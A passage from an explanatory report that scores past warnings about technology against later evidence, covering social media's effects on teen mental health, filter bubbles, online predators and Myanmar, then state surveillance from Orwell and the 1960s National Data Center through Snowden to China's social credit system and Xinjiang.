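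| *EPIC 2014*: the Times goes offline | Size | 4 | 0 / 0 | It lives mainly on digital subscribers |
| *EPIC 2014*: the press all but disappears | Size | 3 | 0 / 1 | Newspapers lost more than half their newsroom jobs |
| ***EPIC 2014* subtotal** | | | **4 of 14 / 8 of 14** | |
| **Total** | | | **7 of 36 / 14 of 38** | |

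## Social media: teenage mental illness, sealed-off opinion and predators

The loneliness Robert Kraut found among early internet users had mostly faded by 2002, perhaps because their friends had come online too. According to the most influential warning about social media, though, the harm began when everyone's friends were online all day. Others warned just as vividly that strangers were hunting children through their MySpace pages, and that feeds would show people only news they agreed with.

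Researchers have had fewer chances to test these warnings than they had to test warnings about television, which reached some towns years after others. The share of American teenagers with a smartphone rose from 23 percent in 2011 to 73 percent in 2015, which left few places that adopted smartphones late to compare with those that adopted them early.

### Athena's summer

*Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?* (Twenge, 2017) describes Athena, a 13-year-old from Houston who had spent most of the summer alone in her room with her phone. "My bed has, like, an imprint of my body," she said. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, had seen teenagers' moods and habits change abruptly around 2012, just as smartphone ownership among Americans passed 50 percent. She wrote that teenagers were on the brink of the worst mental-health crisis in decades, that much of it could be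 traced to their phones, and that girls were beginning to close the gap with boys in suicide. She thought the next decade might bring more adults who knew the right emoji for a situation "but not the right facial expression".

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, blamed teenage mental illness on a "phone-based childhood" that had replaced play and face-to-face friendship between 2010 and 2015. He made this argument in his 2024 bestseller *The Anxious Generation* and in a related essay, *End the Phone-Based Childhood Now* (Haidt, 2024). In the essay, he reported that American rates of depression and anxiety had risen by more than half in many studies from 2010 to 2019, that suicide among girls aged 10 to 14 had risen 131 percent, and that similar patterns had appeared in Britain, Canada, Australia, the Nordic countries and beyond.

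Haidt's book also makes a specific forecast. It proposes four norms, listed on the book's website, The Anxious Generation: no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools, and more independence and free play. Haidt wrote that a community adopting all four would see substantial improvement in young people's mental health within two years.

### What happened to the figures

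Twenge was right about the crisis. The federal government's household survey found that 8.2 percent of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2011 and 15.7 percent in 2019. The figure for 2021 was 20.8 percent, but the survey's methods had changed, and CBS News reports that the agency behind it has cautioned against direct comparisons with earlier years.

The trend has reversed since 2021. The *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026), from the same survey, shows teenage depression falling every year, to 15.1 percent in 2025. The share of teenagers who reported attempting suicide fell from 3.6 to 2.9 percent. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, shows a similar decline in hospital records. Such visits fell from 99.6 per 10,000 emergency visits by 12- to 17-year-olds in 2021 to 78.9 in 2025, although the 2025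 figure was slightly higher than in 2024.

The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining* reports that suicide among people aged 10 to 24 fell between 2021 and 2024, mainly among boys and young men, while the rate for girls and young women did not change significantly. Among children aged 10 to 14, the gap Twenge mentioned between boys' and girls' suicide rates has nearly closed. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Girls’ suicide rate among ages 10 to 14 soars, study finds*, the girls' rate rose from 0.51 per 100,000 in 2007 to 2.28 in 2024, and the boys' rate from 1.20 to 2.38. Older teenage boys still die by suicide far more often than girls, so her claim is only half right.

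Part of the measured rise may come from better detection. The economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie (2024) studied New Jersey hospital records and attributed much of the increase in suicide-related visits to new screening recommendations and a change in diagnostic codes. Those changes cannot explain the rise in deaths.

Haidt's claim that teenage mental health declined internationally is better supported for distress than for suicide. In England, health service surveys found a probable mental disorder in about one child in eight in 2017 and one in five in 2023. Suicide among girls and young women rose across the English-speaking countries, but not uniformly across Europe.

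### Did the phones do it?

Twenge reported that eighth-graders who used social media heavily had a 27 percent higher risk of depression than others. She conceded that her comparisons could not prove that screens caused unhappiness, since unhappy teenagers might go online more. Critics thought she had relied too heavily on such figures. New America (2017) quoted the psychologist Sarah Rose Cavanagh, who called the evidence "cherry-picked".

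Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) addressed that complaint in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*. A researcher with a large survey can define "well-being" and "technology use" in thousands of reasonable ways, and can choose whichever gives the most striking result. Orben and Przybylski tested the whole range of definitions on data from more than 355,000 teenagers and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Regularly eating potatoes had a nearly as negative association with well-being.

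Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues replied in *Underestimating Digital Media Harm* (2020) that this average mixed television with Instagram and boys with girls. For girls and social media alone, Haidt puts the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.2.

A large increase in risk can also produce only a small correlation. Suppose a fifth of teenagers use social media heavily, and 20 percent of them are depressed, against 10 percent of the rest. Heavy users then have twice the risk of depression, yet the correlation is only 0.12. Centerwall had defended his television figures with a similar argument. But even if heavy use caused the whole difference, ending it would prevent only 2 of every 12 cases. Heavy use could therefore pose a serious risk to heavy users without causing most of a national rise in which depression nearly doubled.

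Experiments provide firmer evidence about cause, mostly for adults. Facebook opened to American colleges one at a time from 2004, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares the early colleges with the late ones. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. In another study, economists paid adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. A much larger trial before the 2020 election had some users leave for six weeks and others for one. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users, and by about 0.11 for women under 25 on Instagram.

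Volunteers in these trials knew what they had given up, which could have affected their answers. Haidt also objects that one person who quits while all her friends stay may be left out. He cites a study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, in which college students wanted about $50 to leave TikTok or Instagram for a month, but many would have paid to have everyone on campus leave together. If Haidt is right, trials on individuals underestimate the benefit of a whole school quitting.

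The psychologist Candice Odgers (2024) reviewed *The Anxious Generation* in Nature and found its central claim unsupported. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and had found no effects, small ones or inconsistent ones. She added that in studies that followed teenagers over time, those who already had problems tended to use social media more. Haidt answered that no rival explanation fits both the timing of the rise in teenage mental illness and its spread across countries. The financial crisis, for example, was receding while American teenagers became more depressed.

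The fall in depression since 2021 is hard to explain with a simple version of Haidt's theory. Pew's surveys from 2022 to 2024 consistently found that about six in ten American teenagers used TikTok and a similar share used Instagram, so less exposure is unlikely to be the reason. The end of pandemic isolation is a more likely explanation. But the 2025 depression figure is still close to that of 2019, so the rise before the pandemic also needs an explanation.

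In their World Happiness Report (2026) chapter, Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch now separate the question of whether social media is a safe product from the question of whether its harms are large enough to move national statistics. The first question covers direct harms such as sexual extortion as well as depression. The evidence that social media is unsafe is considerably stronger than the evidence that it has moved national statistics.

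### Juries and an age limit

The courts have mostly dealt with the question of teenage mental illness. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes the March verdict for Kaley, a young woman who had used social media compulsively since early childhood. The Los Angeles jury blamed Meta and YouTube for her depression and anxiety. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, according to Good Morning America (2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict, and BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta has appealed.

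Meta then agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child protection to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that thousands of other suits are still pending. A civil jury decides whether a company's conduct probably harmed one person, without estimating how much of a national trend the company caused. A settlement establishes even less, because companies settle partly to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

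Australia has provided the largest test of removing teenagers from social media together. Since December 2025 its law has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports the regulator's first data. By March, the share of under-16s with an account had fallen from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, but the share using any platform, with or without an account, had fallen only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) summarizes a separate study of 408 teenagers, which found that 15 to 19 percent had used fake accounts.

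These numbers measure use, and the resulting change in mental health would be hard to detect in any survey. Even if quitting halved a child's risk of depression, from 16 to 8 percent, a 4.4-point fall in use would lower the national rate by only about a third of a point. Disappointing mental health figures from Australia over the next year or two would therefore be weak evidence against Haidt's theory unless enforcement improves.

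Both sides have described evidence that would change their minds. Sceptics such as Odgers and Orben want trials on teenagers themselves, with outcomes chosen in advance and effects that last. Haidt wants trials that change whole schools or friendship groups. A study in Bradford, England, could satisfy both. Researchers including Orben announced in January 2026 that it would limit social media for whole year groups and compare them with others. If well-run trials of this kind found no effect, that would seriously weaken Haidt's explanation. His critics would find it hard to dismiss a large and lasting improvement. Until then, the claim that phones caused much of the rise in teenage mental illness is unsettled.

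### The filter bubble

Eli Pariser, an activist who had run the American campaign group MoveOn, published *The Filter Bubble* in 2011. He described two friends who searched Google for "BP" during the company's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One saw investment information and the other saw news of the spill. Pariser warned that companies' algorithms were building "a unique universe of information for each of us", so that people would no longer see opposing views or know what they were missing.

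He was right that algorithms would choose much of what people see, but his Google story was not typical of search. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues compared results across 200 users' accounts and found that personalization changed about 12 percent of the results, largely because of location.

People's news diets were also less separate than he feared, at least at first. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011) found that the average conservative visited news sites whose audience was 60.6 percent conservative, while the average liberal visited sites whose audience was 53.1 percent conservative. That gap of 7.5 points was smaller than the 10.4 points for national newspapers and much smaller than the roughly 30 points for people's circles of trusted friends. Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) followed the browsing of 50,000 Americans and found that articles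 reached through social media or search were more partisan than those people went to directly, but that these routes also exposed readers to more material from the other side.

In a 2015 study of 10.1 million Facebook users, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic tried to separate the algorithm's effect from that of users' own choices. They found that ranking removed about 5 percent of the opposing news shared by conservatives' friends and 8 percent of that shared by liberals' friends. Users' choice of friends narrowed what they saw more than ranking did. Critics noted that the researchers worked for Facebook and that the study covered only the minority of users who stated their politics in their profiles.

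Segregation on Facebook later looked much greater. Research on 208 million American users in 2020 found that conservatives and liberals saw largely different political news, and that part of the site was almost entirely conservative. About half of what the median user saw came from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and about 15 percent came from sources on the other side.

Would breaking the bubble have changed anyone's mind? Outside academics and Meta ran three-month experiments around the 2020 election, with more than 20,000 users in each:

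- Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut like-minded content on Facebook by about a third. Users' political attitudes did not measurably change.
- Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but became neither more nor less polarized.

The best objection is that the comparison group, which kept the ordinary feed, saw less misinformation than usual because Meta had introduced emergency measures against it during the study (Bagchi and colleagues, 2024). The study also lasted only three months, a short time to reverse the effects of a decade of reading.

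Two newer experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Users' warmth toward the other party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) assigned nearly 5,000 users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved users' opinions on several issues to the right, but turning it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This could also explain why the 2020 experiments found so little effect from switching ranking off.

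Pariser's account of how the harm happens therefore needs amending. Users still see opposing views, and in the X experiments the harm came partly from seeing them in hostile posts chosen to hold their attention. Just showing people more opposing content, which is roughly what Pariser wanted, could make them angrier.

### Predators on MySpace

In April 2006 the US attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, said that by one estimate 50,000 predators were online at any moment, prowling for children. The television series *To Catch a Predator*, which lured men to a house with decoys posing as young teenagers, used the same number. Reporters who tried to trace it found no study behind it. Ken Lanning, a former FBI specialist in crimes against children, recalled that in the 1980s 50,000 had also circulated as the number of children abducted by strangers each year. In July 2006 the House of Representatives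 voted 410 to 15 to require schools and libraries that took federal internet subsidies to restrict access to social networks. The Senate never voted on the bill.

The Crimes against Children Research Center at the University of New Hampshire ran national surveys of internet users aged 10 to 17 in 2000, 2005 and 2010. The share who had received an unwanted sexual approach online in the past year fell from 19 percent in 2000 to 13 percent in 2005 and 9 percent in 2010. Many of the approaches came from other young people.

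Arrest records also contradicted the story of the stranger posing as a teenager. *Online "Predators" and Their Victims* (Wolak, Finkelhor and colleagues, 2008) found that only 5 percent of offenders who met victims online had pretended to be teenagers. Most were open about wanting sex, and their victims, mainly aged 13 to 17, often met them more than once. A follow-up counted 615 arrests in 2006 for crimes against actual young victims met online, up from 508 in 2000. These made up about 1 percent of all arrests for sex crimes against minors. Arrests of men who had approached police decoys rose much faster, from 644 to 3,100, so the total number of arrests partly depended on how many officers were posing as children. The researchers found no sign that offenders were using details from profiles to stalk or abduct children.

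Arrest figures miss crimes that nobody reports, and later evidence has weakened the early reassurance about predators. Reports of online enticement to America's national clearinghouse rose from about 187,000 in 2023 to 546,000 in 2024, although some of the increase came from a new law requiring companies to report such cases. Criminal gangs now pose as girls, persuade boys to send sexual pictures and then demand money, and dozens of boys have killed themselves after such threats. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from predators.

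The disguise that was rare in 2006 is now common, but the motive is usually money and the criminal may be on another continent. Teaching a boy never to meet strangers would not protect him from a blackmailer who doesn't want to meet him.

### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Marzuki Darusman, who led a United Nations inquiry, said the following March that social media had played a "determining role". Facebook, which was effectively the internet for many people in the country, had for years carried posts calling the Rohingya vermin and invaders, some of them from fake accounts run by the military. The company admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people inciting violence on its platform.

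People in Myanmar warned of something like this, though none of the famous warnings about social media described it. Matt Schissler, a researcher working there, wrote a 2014 conference paper titled *Echo Chambers in Myanmar: Social Media and the Ideological Justifications for Mass Violence*. That July a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off deadly riots in Mandalay. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology center in Yangon, told Facebook staff that the site could play the part radio had played in Rwanda's genocide. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had repeatedly received such warnings and had very few Burmese speakers reviewing posts.

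It is harder to say how much of the violence Facebook caused. Myanmar's army had expelled Rohingya in 1978 and the early 1990s, and deadly attacks took place in 2012, when few people in the country were online. Schissler and Madden identified the mechanism correctly, but their warnings fail the test of influence, so the totals exclude them. Both resemble the women Sarah Jackson described, who wrote about abuse on Twitter years before most people noticed it.

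### The marks

Twenge looked ahead a decade, to 2027, and Haidt's book is under three years old, so their claims get today's mark in both columns. Pariser's does too, because fifteen years from his book's publication is 2026. The MySpace warnings get a separate first mark, for 2021. The table omits Gonzales's figure of 50,000 online predators because nobody could have counted them.

| Claim | Component | Difficulty | Marks (own date / 2026) | Reason |
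|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenge: teenagers face the worst mental-health crisis in decades | Size | 3 | 2 / 2 | Depression kept rising and peaked at about one in five in 2021 |
| Twenge: girls close the suicide gap with boys | Size | 3 | 1 / 1 | Nearly closed at ages 10 to 14, still wide among older teenagers |
| Haidt: the same decline appears across rich countries | Size | 2 | 1 / 1 | True of distress in many countries, uneven for suicide |
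| Haidt: heavy use damages some teenagers' mental health | Mechanism | 2 | 1 / 1 | Small effects in young adults, few good trials below 18 |
| Twenge and Haidt: phones caused much of the rise | Mechanism | 3 | Unsettled / Unsettled | Experts split; no adequate trial of whole groups has reported |
| Twenge and Haidt: phone-raised adults are worse at face-to-face contact | Mechanism | 4 | Unsettled / Unsettled | No good measure of the skill over time |
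| Haidt: communities that adopt all four norms improve within two years | Size | 4 | Unsettled / Unsettled | No adequate test yet |
| Pariser: algorithms choose much of what people see online | Use | 2 | 2 / 2 | Ranked feeds are standard |
| Pariser: people who search the same words see very different results | Mechanism | 3 | 0 / 0 | About 12 percent differed, mostly by location |
| Pariser: feeds cut people off from opposing views | Mechanism | 3 | 1 / 1 | News diets on Facebook diverged, but few users saw one side only |
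| Pariser: the filtering drives political division | Mechanism | 3 | 1 / 1 | No effect in the 2020 trials, small effects on X |
| MySpace alarm: predators pose as children | Mechanism | 3 | 0 / 1 | Rare in arrest data, now common in sexual extortion |
| MySpace alarm: strangers use profiles to find and abduct children | Mechanism | 3 | 0 / 0 | No such pattern in arrest data |
| MySpace alarm: sexual approaches grow as children join | Size | 2 | 1 / 1 | Fell until 2010; reports have since soared |
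| **Total** | | | **10 of 22 / 11 of 22** | |

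## Surveillance: from the computer dossier to the social credit score

The older warnings about surveillance blamed the state, which would use cameras and computers to keep a file on everyone, whereas warnings about social media mostly blamed companies and predatory strangers. The best-known expression of the fear of state surveillance is George Orwell's 1949 novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. As 1984 approached, an American brain researcher tried to count how many of its predictions had come true.

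### Counting Orwell's hits

David Goodman listed 137 predictions in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and said in *Countdown to 1984*, a 1978 article in the magazine The Futurist, that most of them had come true. But a bibliography in the Library of Congress' *George Orwell & Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1985) describes his list as technical predictions that "have either come true or could soon come true", which would include predictions that had not yet come true.

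Goodman also matched the novel to events loosely. He gave examples from his list in *The 60th Anniversary of Orwell's 1984* (2009), an article in The New American, a magazine of the anti-communist John Birch Society. The torturers in the novel tell Winston Smith that he is mentally ill, and Goodman matched this to a forthcoming psychiatric manual that critics thought would label too many people as sick. Orwell's superpowers fight over an area with corners at Tangier, Brazzaville, Darwin and Hong Kong. Goodman matched this to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the area covers so much of Africa and Asia that it has rarely been free of war. He matched the telescreens, which watch the viewer, to the growing size of ordinary television sets.

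These examples come from thirty years after his original tally, so they illustrate his method better than his 1978 verdicts. In the same article he conceded that the United States did not silence its critics, hold show trials or routinely falsify the truth. Those practices are central to the novel, but in a list of 137 items they count for no more than the large screens.

Isaac Asimov reread the novel for a newspaper syndicate and reached nearly the opposite verdict. In *Isaac Asimov on 1984* (1980), he wrote that in almost all cases its world bore no relation to the real 1980s. Orwell's characters smoke and drink gin, but he imagined no new drugs, no change in the position of women and no struggle over oil. Asimov gave him credit mainly for international politics, because Orwell had foreseen three rival superpowers and the hostility between Russia and China before the Chinese communists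 had won their civil war.

Asimov thought Orwell's telescreen would never work, guessing that the state would need five watchers for every person watched, and then more people to watch the watchers. He wrote that Orwell had failed to imagine computers, "or he would have placed everyone under non-human surveillance". Non-human surveillance was the better forecast, since software can now recognize faces and transcribe speech without a human watcher. But Asimov thought that computers in tax offices and credit bureaus were leading toward *Nineteen Eighty-Four* only "in fevered imaginations", which looks too confident now.

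### A data center for statisticians

The National Data Center that drew such a backlash in 1966 began as a proposal from researchers. According to *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013), social scientists recommended in 1965 that a center store the figures collected by federal statistical agencies and make them available for research. The government already held more than 3 billion records on individuals, according to a 1966 survey cited by The Hedgehog Review.

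Arthur Miller, a law professor at the University of Michigan, made the best-known attack on the plan. The Atlantic put his article, *The National Data Center and Personal Privacy*, on its cover in November 1967, with a drawing of an evil Uncle Sam in a dark control room. Miller (1967) described a computer that could never forget anything and might become the heart of a government surveillance system. He warned that it could lay bare people's finances and associations. According to Boing Boing, he also feared for their health records, and thought all of this information might be open "even to casual observers". Gizmodo Australia quotes a passage in which he said that even the most innocuous center could be a "foot in the door". According to Government Executive's *When the Government Wanted a Database of Everyone's IQ* (2014), he worried about mistakes in the files even more than about deliberate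 abuse.

In his 1971 book *The Assault on Privacy*, which Bunk excerpts, Miller also expected that people would eventually get most of their knowledge through terminals in homes, schools and offices, connected to local and international computer networks.

Yorsz (1976), in *A Study of the Movement for A National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)*, recounts how congressional hearings and public criticism stopped the data center. Nobody can therefore know whether it would have grown into a surveillance system. Miller was trying to prevent the center, so its absence should not count against him, but it does not prove him right either.

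The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008), in *1967 Article on Data Privacy and Security*, called Miller remarkably accurate about both the future importance of computers and the ways the government would abuse them. One of Schneier's readers replied that Visa had more data on people than the government did.

### What computers had changed by 1972

Alan Westin, whose 1968 story had imagined four master files on every American, soon led a three-year study for the National Academy of Sciences that let him look for such files. He and the sociologist Michael Baker wrote its report, *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972). Computers and Automation (1973) published a summary. The researchers collected documents on more than 500 organizations, received over 1,500 replies to a mail survey, and visited 55 of the organizations with the most advanced use of computers. These included the FBI's National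 Crime Information Center, Bank of America, the credit bureau TRW, the insurer Mutual of Omaha and the Mormon Church.

Commentators had predicted that computers would lead organizations to collect more intrusive details, merge separate files and pass them to new recipients. Westin and Baker found that this had not yet happened in the overwhelming majority of the 55 organizations they studied. Most had kept the rules they used for paper files, and even the most advanced still kept their most sensitive information on paper. People's rights to inspect and correct their files had not changed.

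With computers, organizations kept fuller and more current records and answered inquiries faster, and police forces and credit bureaus that had always shared information now shared far more of it. Westin and Baker blamed the exaggerated public picture partly on managers who had boasted about their systems. They feared that people who believed they had already lost their privacy would give up defending it.

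The 55 visits are good evidence that the dossier society did not yet exist, since less advanced organizations were unlikely to have gone further. But researchers could visit only organizations that let them in. At the time, the National Security Agency was secretly receiving copies of most international telegrams leaving the United States, and the CIA was building a computer index of some 300,000 names from its spying on the antiwar movement. Americans learned about both programs only in the mid-1970s.

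Westin and Baker themselves expected no radical change in computing during the 1970s, but thought that sharing data would become easier and cheaper. They predicted that one or two large systems would dominate each field, such as bank accounts, charge cards and airline reservations, and that investigators would find these systems very inviting. They were right about cards, where Visa and Mastercard dominate, and wrong about American banking, which still has thousands of banks. The totals below exclude this forecast because it had no story attached.

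### A surveillance system for the KGB

In October 1971, academics and technologists at a conference at Georgetown were asked to imagine that they were advising the head of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, and to design a system for watching everyone in the Soviet Union without being too obtrusive. Gizmodo's *1970s Researchers Predicted Debit Cards Would Be Great For Surveillance* describes the electronic payment system they proposed.

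The computer scientist Paul Armer retold the exercise in 1975 as a warning to Americans. He described a clerk putting a customer's card into a terminal, which contacts the bank and moves the money. If every purchase over $10 had to go through such a system, it would record where the buyer was each time. Armer thought the danger depended on the share of transactions recorded, how centralized the data was, and how fast the information moved.

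This warning is much easier to check than most because its three conditions can be tested separately. Cash now accounts for a small share of American payments, and a card payment reaches the bank in seconds, so two of Armer's conditions hold. The third does not hold because the records are spread among thousands of banks, card companies and shops.

That December, the journalist Tad Szulc published another warning in Washington Monthly, about the ARPANET, the Pentagon's research network and a forerunner of the internet. R Street Institute's *Washington Monthly was warning about domestic digital surveillance…40 years ago* quotes him at length. Szulc asked whether the "next Nixon" could turn the network into a police tool that would instantly give every agency everything on file about any citizen. He added that he had no evidence anyone had designed it for domestic intelligence, and officials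 told him that it carried only scientific data.

Gizmodo and R Street revived these two warnings after 2013 because both suddenly looked prescient, so they don't show how accurate the decade's warnings were in general.

### What Snowden revealed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a huge collection of the agency's secret documents. The first one they published was a court order requiring Verizon to hand over daily records of its customers' calls. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of the calls, though not what people said, and the NSA kept them for five years. Under another program, PRISM, the agency obtained messages and files from Google, Facebook, Apple and other companies. Its targets were foreigners abroad, but it also collected the messages of Americans who wrote to them.

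This comes close to Miller's warning about people's associations, since a list of calls shows who knows whom. His fear about finances also came partly true. Citing the documents, Der Spiegel reported that an NSA database held 180 million financial records in 2011, most of them from card transactions, although the agency was mainly interested in other countries. No comparable program for Americans' health records came to light.

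Miller's "casual observers" also appeared. The NSA's inspector general reported a dozen cases since 2003 of staff misusing the agency's surveillance powers, in several cases to spy on current or former partners. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check files of 21.5 million people, including details of their debts, foreign contacts and psychological treatment.

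The ARPANET's successor, the internet, did become a tool for domestic intelligence, as Szulc had feared. From 2004 to 2011 the NSA collected records of Americans' emails in bulk. His picture of every agency knowing everything was much less accurate. In 2000 the CIA knew that an al-Qaeda suspect had flown to Los Angeles, but he was not put on a watchlist until August 2001, weeks before he helped hijack a plane on September 11. Snowden's documents later described a search tool that let analysts at about two dozen agencies look up call and email records, which is a great deal of sharing but still well short of what Szulc feared.

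Miller and Szulc both expected the government to exploit files that it had collected itself. The NSA instead took much of its material from companies that had collected it for billing or advertising. Phone apps also recorded where people went, data brokers sold the records, and federal agencies bought some of them. A report by advisers to the US director of national intelligence, released in 2023, pointed out that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had produced the same result without government involvement.

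Face recognition also relies heavily on private collections. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from websites and sold police the ability to search them. Miller's worry about mistakes also applies to face recognition. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software matched an old driver's license photograph of him to a shop's security video.

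Forecasts of secret activity are hard to mark accurately. A careful marker in 2012, before the Snowden documents came out, would have given Miller and Szulc lower marks than a marker in 2014, although the NSA had been running most of these programs for years. The marks below for past dates use what is known now, and some may still be too low. A warning that has come true can also become less true later, as happened when Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015.

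### The score that did not arrive

Miller's warning took more than forty years to come partly true. The warnings about China's social credit system forecast harm within about two years and were wrong about the date.

The 2020 date in Mike Pence's forecast came from the Chinese government. In 2014 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to build a "social credit system" by 2020. The plan covered honesty in government, business, the courts and society at large, but it did not include a single score for each citizen.

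Western writers added the idea of a score. In October 2017 the British author Rachel Botsman asked readers of Wired to imagine a world in which the state tracked what they bought, where they went and who their friends were, then turned it all into a public rating that could decide whether they got a mortgage or a date. Much of the detail in such accounts came from Sesame Credit, a voluntary scheme that the payments company Ant Financial had launched in 2015. It scored users up to 950 and let those with high scores hire bicycles or book hotels without a deposit. Readers could easily mistake this company loyalty scheme for a preview of the state's plan.

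By the end of 2020 China had several separate systems:

- **Blacklists.** Courts published the names of people who ignored judgments, usually by not paying debts, and barred them from flights and high-speed trains. Officials reported that by the end of 2018 they had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets. That number counts attempts, so one debtor could appear in it many times.
- **Company records.** Every business had an 18-digit code, which regulators used to pool its licenses, fines and tax offenses.
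- **Local pilots.** Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, started each resident at 1,000 points, adding some for volunteering and deducting some for traffic offenses. In September 2020 the city of Suzhou announced a "civility" score and suspended it within days after a public outcry.

None of these added up to a national score for individuals, and China still does not have one. In March 2025 the Communist Party and the government issued 23 measures for the system, mostly about records on businesses and officials and rules for blacklists.

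A travel ban for debtors falls far short of the control over "virtually every facet of human life" that Pence described, though the bans were real and severe. The courts also list people for failing to obey a judgment, so the list can include poor debtors as well as rich ones who hide their money.

A system much closer to that phrase already existed in Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. Police there combined checkpoints, cameras, phone searches and household visits in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's phone app for officers. The app prompted them to investigate people who used too much electricity, avoided the front door or had any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, on their phones. Officials also collected DNA and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65. By most estimates the authorities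 detained a million or more people, mostly Uyghurs, in camps.

Vincent Brussee's complaint that the imaginary score drew attention away from real surveillance is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. Pence condemned the Xinjiang camps in the same speech, and Western newspapers reported on them widely. The idea of a score more clearly misled people about how the surveillance worked. Anyone looking for a number attached to each citizen would have missed police lists, checkpoints and phone searches, and might have concluded that the alarm was baseless when they found no number. Asimov had made the same complaint about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, writing that if we trusted its details, we would end up "defending ourselves against assaults from the wrong direction".

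### Capability, builder, purpose and date

The forecasters were most accurate about what the technology could do. Miller and Armer understood in general terms what networked computers could record, decades before most people had used one. The forecasters were less accurate about who would build the systems and why. In the United States, companies collected most of the data to bill customers, prevent fraud and sell advertising, and the government later obtained data from them through court orders or by buying it.

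Forecasters were wrong about who would build the dossiers, and their mistake affected the law. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts what federal agencies do with their own files. It does not limit what private companies collect, and government agencies later bought some of those companies' data.

The forecasts were least accurate about dates. The systems Westin predicted for 1975 and Pence predicted for 2020 did not exist by those years. Even writers who knew the technology well set their dates too early, which may be because a story has to happen soon to frighten its readers.

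Xinjiang is the strongest evidence for the warnings. Within a few years, the Chinese state built a surveillance system there for the purpose Miller feared. But the technology alone was a poor guide to which country would become a surveillance state. China had no independent court, legislature or press that could stop the system, while in the United States of the 1960s, Congress and the newspapers stopped even a data center meant for statisticians.

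### The marks

Pence's and Botsman's forecasts were about 2020, so their first mark is for that year. The other forecasts had no dates, so their first mark is for fifteen years after publication, as in the earlier cases. Orwell's novel gets no marks. The total excludes Armer's and Szulc's warnings, which were little known at the time.

| Claim | Component | Difficulty | Marks (own date / 2026) | Reason |
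|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller: a harmless data center grows into a surveillance system | Mechanism | 3 | Unsettled / Unsettled | Congress stopped the center |
| Miller: government computers expose people's finances, associations and health | Mechanism | 3 | 0 / 1 | Phone records and stolen files, but no central system |
| Miller: people get most of their knowledge through networked computers | Use | 3 | 0 / 2 | Few were connected in 1986; nearly everyone is now |
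| Pence: China gives every citizen a score by 2020 | Use | 2 | 0 / 0 | Only local and company schemes |
| Pence: the system controls virtually every facet of life | Size | 4 | 0 / 0 | Xinjiang comes close, but through a separate police system |
| Botsman: purchases, movements and friendships feed the state's score | Mechanism | 3 | 0 / 0 | Sesame Credit was private and voluntary |
| Botsman: people on blacklists cannot fly | Mechanism | 1 | 2 / 2 | Already happening when she wrote |
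| **Total** | | | **2 of 12 / 5 of 12** | |
| Armer: electronic payments record most purchases | Use | 2 | 1 / 2 | Credit cards were common by 1990; most payments are now electronic |
| Armer: the state uses payment records for surveillance | Mechanism | 3 | 1 / 1 | Investigators use them, but no agency sees every purchase |
| Szulc: the government uses the network for domestic spying | Mechanism | 3 | 0 / 2 | Bulk collection of Americans' email records, 2004–11 |
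| Szulc: every agency can instantly see everything on file | Size | 4 | 0 / 1 | Wide sharing since 2001, but far from complete |
| **Outside the total** | | | **2 of 8 / 6 of 8** | |

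## Adding up the marks and allowing for harms that warnings prevented

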